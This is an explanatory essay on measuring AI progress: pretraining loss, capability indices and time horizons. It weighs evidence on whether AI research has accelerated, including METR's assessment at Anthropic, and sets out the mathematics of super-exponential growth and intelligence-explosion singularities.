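Pretraining loss has the steadiest relation to compute. For a given training method, it falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The ECI's relation to compute is looser. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, but ten times as much compute added about 11 ECI points in the second generation and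 only 7 in Llama 3.1. Combined with their formula for time horizons, these slopes imply that 1% more compute lengthens the horizon by 0.44% to 0.74%. The figure for Llama 3.1 is 0.44%, almost the same as the 0.45% that Whitfill and colleagues estimated partly from that family. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 4x to 20x a year, depending on which generation's slope is used.

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but not in every domain. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and METR found the same for video understanding. These findings weaken the case for time horizon as the best guide to economic value, which rests on the fact that employers pay for labour by the hour. Even in software, the gap that Naam describes between METR's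 chart and real work is widening. The two therefore have different growth rates, and forecasters can't correct for the gap as they could if it were constant.

The ECI covers more subjects, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that its benchmarks often lack realism and lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single score also hides specialisation, as with some Claude models that do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks can change the trend as well as the ranking. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index built from one coding benchmark, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although the other metrics did.

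Pretraining loss is the hardest of these measures to relate to useful work. OpenAI reports that its models could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, reason productively step by step at 0.91, and do transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. But OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels, so predicting the loss is not yet enough to predict what a model can do.

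Loss also doesn't capture gains from later training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, mostly because OpenAI had trained its models to reason. Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because they use different training data, test sets and ways of splitting text into tokens.

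Nobody has established a stable relation between any of these three measures and the speed of research. Ord notes that the time horizon measures a duration, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean that AI builds its successor faster. Many recent models of AI-driven research avoid the problem by tracking how efficiently AI systems use compute. A doubling of efficiency has a clear meaning, because the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. This doubles the amount of AI labour, but not its quality. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of systems good at work whose results no algorithm can reliably score.

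## Evidence that AI progress has sped up

If progress speeds up permanently, the trend line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards and stays steeper. Most AI trends that researchers have checked since 2024 show an upward bend. Researchers disagree about its causes, and therefore about whether the steeper slope will last.

### Testing for a change of slope

The simplest test fits the data twice, first with one straight line and then with two lines that meet at a date τ:

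y = a + b·t

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is a score such as the ECI, or the logarithm of a quantity such as the time horizon. The last term is zero before τ and then grows with time, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it.

The bent line always fits at least as well, because setting c to zero turns it back into the straight one. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

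BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of observations and k is the number of fitted parameters. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. The bent line has two more parameters, c and τ, so it is preferred only if it lowers the first term by more than 2·ln(n).

The six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, with METR's revised time horizons, show how this test can mislead. If we measure errors in doublings, the RSS is 1.77 for a straight line and 0.17 for a line that bends in 2023. The bend lowers the BIC's first term by 14.0 and adds a penalty of only 3.6, so the BIC strongly favours a break. But the break depends on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, since the other five models lie close to one straight line. The test also can't date the break, because any date between March and November 2023 fits equally well. The BIC is an approximation for large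 samples, and six models are far too few for it to be reliable.

A stricter test is to fit each curve to the early data and see how well it predicts the later data. An unnecessary bend usually makes those predictions worse.

Even a real break in a trend may be a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in slope. Suppose a time horizon has been doubling every seven months. If a new training method adds two doublings at once and the old pace then resumes, every later milestone arrives 14 months early. If the doubling time instead falls permanently to three and a half months, a milestone four doublings away also arrives 14 months early, but one twelve doublings away arrives 42 months early. A jump that takes a year or two looks like a steeper slope while it is happening.

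Reinforcement learning may have caused a slow jump of this kind. Developers at first spent very little compute on it compared with pretraining, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Suppose pretraining compute grows 4x a year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of that amount and grows 40x a year. The two would be equal after two years. From then on, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the developer's whole training budget, and shifting the rest of the budget into it would only double it once. On this argument, the catch-up moved the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year, and the trend should return to its old slope once the catch-up ends. With Grok 4, xAI appears to have nearly completed the catch-up by July 2025.

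### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, came out a few months after April, but developers may have been using more reinforcement learning before its release.

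In April 2026, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested the idea more thoroughly on data from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each metric, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. It compared the curves' predictions for the six months after the fitted data, then added the next observation and repeated the comparison. To check whether a ranking depended on a single AI model, it dropped observations and ranked the curves again. It also prepared the data in four ways, since a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

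On the first three metrics, Epoch AI got the best predictions from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual metrics nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions under which developers have recently been training models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

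The agreement between the other three metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. If developers train for the skills that these benchmarks test, all three will show faster progress, whether or not other abilities improve faster. The study also can't rule out that the speed-up was a temporary catch-up, because developers were still scaling up reinforcement learning for much of the period in which reasoning models improved quickly.

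Results from early 2026 are evidence against an early return to the old growth rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, a 70% higher growth rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

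Mythos Preview also scored unusually high on the ECI. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists several possible reasons. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of compute, which Todd infers from a price about five times higher. Models could be learning general skills that help with long tasks of every kind. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast, though Todd did not believe this at the time. Only the last two explanations would give us reason to expect the faster pace to continue, and outsiders can't use the scores of released models to distinguish them from the others.

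### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, spending on AI agents, counts of merged code, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

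METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave a figure near two.

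METR's estimate is higher than an earlier one of 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change of slope. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. However, they strongly affect the slope because they are the newest points on the chart, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check them.

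Toby Ord still prefers to explain the acceleration as a one-off jump. As Rodriguez summarises the objection, Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring such a jump. If the fit allows for it, the later slope is only about 1.4 times the earlier one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not fully answer Ord, because Anthropic's total training compute could have grown steadily while one model received an unusually large share of it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which the public can't see.

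Anthropic's progress also looks less exceptional compared with its competitors'. METR says the company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

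### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In the AECI estimate, Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9. If METR's share applies here, AI accounts for about 0.7 of that increase, and without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

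METR credits AI with some of the acceleration, partly because it doubts that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have sustained it for a year, although they could have started it. It believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI having contributed. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

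The staff surveys are much weaker evidence. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate. Even if it is right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because researchers also need compute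 for their experiments.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam reports their analysis and notes that it doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR rules out one such input, faster growth in training compute, as an explanation, but it hasn't published enough evidence for others to reproduce the 80% figure.

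Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish also agrees that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and that the amount is hard to measure.

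The redactions don't seem to have hidden signs of a smaller speed-up. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, and Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has reached its own threshold of two years' progress in one.

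The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is therefore fairly strong, at least on tasks that are easy to grade. The speed-up could plausibly be any size from Ord's figure of 1.4 upwards, and the estimate of how much is due to AI rests mostly on METR's judgement. METR saw nothing likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A speed-up alone does not show that the feedback can sustain itself.

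### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* offers evidence from a second company and an earlier stage of training. It gives the loss of 13 base models (models that have only been through pretraining) on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. They found a break in February 2026, after which loss fell 7.1 times as fast as before.

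A constant growth rate of compute would make the fall in loss slow down. Researchers usually model the loss L as:

L = E + B·C^(−α)

C is effective compute, E is the floor set by the unpredictable part of the text, and B and α are constants. If C grows at a constant rate g, the gap between L and E shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Loss falls by α·g·(L − E) per year, so it falls more slowly as the gap closes. If this formula held throughout, a sevenfold rise in the slope would mean that effective compute in pretraining was growing more than seven times as fast as before.

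This is easier to believe if that growth rate was abnormally low before 2026, as the nearly flat loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could also use the larger data centres that had become available. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

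If gw is right, the steep slope is a catch-up and will not last, and the average over the whole period would be a better guide to the long-run pace. Combining the two slopes from 2022 to November 2026 gives an average fall of roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration in the same year to AI. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different companies and measures, but OpenAI's shows that a sharp acceleration doesn't have to come from AI doing research.

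Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who mentions the concern, doubts it but considers it possible, partly because the test set is small. One possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens cover 5% more text on average, each is harder to predict, and an equally good model would show a loss about 5% higher. That would have hidden an improvement of about 0.045 in the early period. Correcting for this would lower the ratio between the two slopes from about seven to between four and five. However, a change made in 2024 can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

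OpenAI's newer training data might also happen to contain more code like the company's own. Microsoft's results are slight evidence against this. It reported that its MAI-2 base model had a loss of 0.819 on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This check is not fully independent, because Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together closely. Most of the 2026 fall in loss is probably real.

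Even so, a sevenfold change in loss does not imply a sevenfold change in capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the loss of several OpenAI models next to their AECI scores, using figures that Kaplan published on 4 December:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

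From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. So in 2024 and 2025, capability grew mainly through reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. At OpenAI, pretraining started to contribute again in 2026. The gains from later training and from pretraining may both have begun as catch-ups. Two catch-ups in a row can look like one lasting acceleration, and a forecaster who extends the recent slope assumes that another source of gains will take over when the second one ends.

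### Success rates on real work

Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks behind most of these findings poorly represent real work. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's monthly records of its coding agents, which the company first published in September 2026 and extended in November using a revised method. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini Argon model.

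Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. METR had warned that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but even a tenfold difference in speed would explain only part of the gap.

A gap between the benchmark and real work does not show that growth is slow. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling time of 131 days, real work would lag the benchmark by 22 months and then improve just as fast. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew so little during 2026.

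The 50% horizon on the same tasks doubled in about five months, so the result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. One reason may be that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. If 10% of requests fail this way, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's success curve with β equal to 1, this halves the 80% horizon. If 20% fail this way, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any realistic length. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for such failures, but the result still depends on how common they are. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

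OpenAI's series starts in January 2026, so it has no earlier slope that could show whether progress on real work has accelerated. It does show that benchmark scores can rise faster without an equally fast rise in dependable work, which is a good reason not to apply METR's factor of two to research as a whole.

### Rates of discovery

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in slope in public records, with January 2026 as a likely break. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

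Reports of software vulnerabilities rose most sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in the whole of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, about eight times the earlier rate. Those of OpenSSL, an encryption library, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. According to the security company VulnCheck, total disclosures rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 10%.

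METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, though the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI also helped settle three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including one of the 18 that the mathematician Stephen Smale posed in 1998 for the next century. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration.

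These surges don't necessarily mean that the underlying capability began improving faster. Models that improve steadily may find almost no vulnerabilities until they become good enough, or cheap enough, to compete with human experts. The number of discoveries then shoots up even though the models are improving at the same pace. People also spent far more looking for vulnerabilities in 2026.

The third category, improvements to algorithms, is the most relevant to AI research. METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series in this category. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025.

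The nanoGPT speedrun is closer to the daily work of an AI company. Competitors train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or 2.5x a year. The five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small part of that reduction. Progress has been regular since September 2025 after months of little change, but METR could not tell whether it had sped up.

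This is the best public evidence against a large effect of AI on algorithmic research, but it is limited. Companies have strong reasons to keep efficiency gains secret, and the public may not have access to the same AI help as the companies do. For example, Anthropic restricts how far Claude Fable 5 will assist with building pretraining systems.

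## Growth that accelerates

A trend line with one bend describes slow exponential growth followed by faster exponential growth. If AI systems keep speeding up the research that produces their successors, the growth rate may instead keep rising, and a forecaster has to choose a rule for how it rises. "Progress gets 10% faster" could describe at least three such rules, one of which reaches infinity within ten years.

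### Three meanings of "10% faster"

Suppose a quantity A starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. Let N be the number of doublings so far, so A = 2^N.

Under rule (a), the pace rises by 0.1 doublings a year every year. After t years the pace is 1 + 0.1·t, and adding it up over time (integrating it) gives:

N = t + 0.05·t²

After five years that comes to 5 + 1.25, or 6.25 doublings.

Under rule (b), the pace rises by 10% every year. It is 1.1^t after t years, and integrating gives:

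N = (1.1^t − 1) / ln 1.1

Five years of this produce 0.611/0.0953, or 6.41 doublings.

Under rule (c), each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes a year, the second 0.9 years and the third 0.81 years, so N doublings take:

t = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(N−1) = 10·(1 − 0.9^N)

Solving for N gives:

N = ln(1 − t/10) / ln 0.9

After five years, N is 6.58. As t approaches 10, the logarithm in the numerator goes to minus infinity, and because ln 0.9 is also negative, N goes to plus infinity. Any finite number of doublings therefore takes less than ten years.

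| Years | Doublings with no acceleration | Rule (a) | Rule (b) | Rule (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 21.9 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 43.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 16.7 | infinite |

After nine years, A has grown about 8,500-fold under rule (a), 19,500-fold under rule (b) and 3.8 million-fold under rule (c). Rule (b) raises the pace once a year, whereas rule (c) raises it once per doubling, so the increases under rule (c) come more often as the doublings get shorter. By year nine, a doubling takes about five weeks under rule (c), compared with five months under rule (b).

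A forecaster could not determine from five years of data which rule applies. The three results lie within a third of a doubling of each other, while METR's time horizon probably strays from its trend by about one doubling in a typical year. The choice of rule also matters little for close targets. Ten doublings take 7.3 years under rule (a) and 6.5 under rule (c), but twenty take 12.4 years under (a) and 8.8 under (c).

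Rule (c), which AI 2027 applied to time horizons, is ambiguous if each doubling is described as "10% faster" than the last. This can mean that each doubling takes 10% less time, or that the pace is 10% higher, in which case each doubling takes 1/1.1 of the time, or only 9.1% less. If the first doubling takes one year, the quantity reaches infinity after 10 years on the first reading and after 1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.21 + … = 11 years on the second. In general, if the first doubling takes D₁ and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction s, the quantity reaches infinity after D₁/s. With a first doubling of one year, that is 20 years if s is 5% and less than 7 years if s is 15%.

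### Growth that depends on the current level

A forecaster who expects acceleration because better AI does better research needs a growth rate that depends on how good the AI is, rather than on the date. The usual equation is:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The exponent p sets how strongly the rate of progress depends on the current level, A. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, and growth is exponential. When p is 2, doubling A quadruples the yearly gain.

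Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is k·A^(p−1). One doubling later, A is twice as large, so the growth rate is 2^(p−1) times as high. Since this is true at every point along the way, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Rule (c) requires 2^(1−p) to equal 0.9, and therefore:

p = 1 − log₂ 0.9 ≈ 1.15

An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity in ten years. To check this, we can raise 2 to the power N, which gives A = (10/(10 − t))^6.58. This is a hyperbola whose growth rate is proportional to A^0.15.

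| p | Type of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear (square root of time) | 4 times | Never |
| 0 | Linear | 2 times | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | Never |
| 1.01 | Hyperbolic | 0.993 times | 145 years |
| 1.15 | Hyperbolic | 0.9 times | 10 years |
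| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 0.71 times | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.5 times | 2 years |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) reports being surprised that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. He then tried smaller exponents of the form (n+1)/n. With k and the starting level both equal to 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite when t equals n. A larger n brings the exponent closer to 1 and delays the singularity, which disappears only in the limit as n goes to infinity, where the solution becomes exp(t).

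In this family of equations, growth is therefore exponential only if p is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge, because with p even slightly below 1 growth eventually falls behind every exponential, and with p even slightly above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date. So much of the debate about self-improving AI is about economic estimates of p.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

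Rules (a) and (b) don't fit the equation for any value of p. Both are super-exponential, because their growth rates rise past every fixed level, yet neither has a singularity. We can compare them with rule (c) by writing the pace in terms of N, the number of doublings so far:

| Rule | Pace, in doublings per year | How the pace rises with N |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | √(1 + 0.2·N) | As a square root |
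| (b) | 1 + 0.095·N | In a straight line |
| (c) | 0.95·1.11^N | Exponentially |

Since N is the logarithm of A, rule (b) makes the growth rate rise in a straight line with the logarithm of A. The simplest equation of this type is:

dA/dt = A·ln A

Dividing by A gives d(ln A)/dt = ln A, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially and A is the exponential of an exponential, which is called double-exponential growth. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, 10,000, 100 million and 10¹⁶ after successive equal intervals. The number of zeros doubles each time, but A is finite at every date.

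There is a general test for a singularity in any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), provided that f(A) is always positive. Climbing from A to A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time from the starting level A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at time t*. Toby Ord calls this the *blow-up condition* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. For f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A·ln A, the time needed to reach a level A is ln(ln A) minus a constant. This time grows extremely slowly with A but has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite. Starting from 10, it takes 4.6 units of time to reach 10¹⁰⁰ and 6.9 to reach 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

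A growth rate of A·ln A is very close to the boundary between growth with and without a singularity. Multiplying it by ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential, still without a singularity, but raising ln A in A·ln A to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Moravec found the same boundary by experiment and called the exercise "tickling the tail of the singularity".

Ord points out that a growth law between A·ln A and A^1.01 could arise naturally if its two factors, A and ln A, have different causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with ln A because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A·ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form for the same reason, and also because infinite knowledge seemed hard to get from a finite world. But Ord accepts that the range is narrow. Growth could easily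 fall outside it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work.

A rising growth rate is not by itself evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as exp(0.05·t²), with t in months, which is the same type of growth as rule (a). A modeller who considers only powers of A would have to misclassify it as hyperbolic.

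More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because the integral depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and measurements can cover only a finite range. Evidence that p has been above 1 so far supports an explosion, but only to the extent that we have reason to think the same relation will hold at much higher levels.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The standard illustration of a technological singularity is older than most of this mathematics. In Ord's retelling, computers double in speed every two years as long as people do the research. Then AI takes over the research, running on those same computers. The first doubling still takes two years, but it makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

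2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p is 2. The first doubling takes two years, so n doublings take 4·(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The original model, from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is less abrupt because machines have to be paid for. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = a·c

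Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. More spending or cheaper computing makes the community grow faster, and a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which sets a at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17.

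If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The equations then reach infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending 100-fold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices offset much of the cut.

Solomonoff considered the middle case realistic. He expected a machine equal to the whole research community to cost about $100 million by 2025, and assumed that someone would spend $10 million a year on such machines. His equations would then reach infinity in about 2036. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but thought the research community would very probably grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

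In his equations, nearly all of that growth comes at the end. The community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches 100 times its original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the equations reach infinity. If anything slowed the process in its last two years, even tenfold growth could be delayed.

### Why the length of each step matters

In Solomonoff's equations, as in every differential equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), an improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

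Every feedback loop has such a delay, but it is often too short to matter. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. We hear a continuous howl, and a continuous equation describes it well enough. The delay is harder to ignore when each step takes several months.

Suppose that each generation of AI takes exactly one year and adds A² to the current level A:

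| Year | A | Growth over the year | Average doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2x | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7x | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43x | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807x | 1.1 months |

The continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from the same level, reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has reached only 2. The stepwise version then grows roughly as a double exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but it has no singularity. It takes a finite number of steps by any given date, and each step adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. The same is true of any rule that adds a finite amount per step, even exp(A).

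Doubling time and generation time are therefore different things, linked by the formula:

doubling time = generation time / doublings per generation

A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the table, the doubling time falls because each generation brings more doublings, while the generation time stays at one year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero shows that growth is super-exponential. To know whether it reaches a singularity, we also need to know how the generation time changes.

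One might suspect that the result depends on progress coming in jumps. Ord notes that it also holds for smooth growth with a fixed delay, where the speed of progress today depends on the level a time T ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

During any period of length T, the speed depends only on levels from the period before. If those levels were finite, A stays finite throughout the new period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

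### Ord's theorem

If the generation time can change, a singularity becomes possible again. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth step and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A, and assume that every step adds something. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The step times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum.

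Ord names the condition on step times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many ever-shorter stages. The condition on gains means that A eventually passes every finite level if the steps go on forever.

If the step times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps are complete by any given date, so A is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A can never exceed its starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many steps. Now suppose both conditions hold, so that the step times have a finite sum t∞ and the gains add up to infinity. A then passes any finite level after finitely many steps, and those steps end before t∞.

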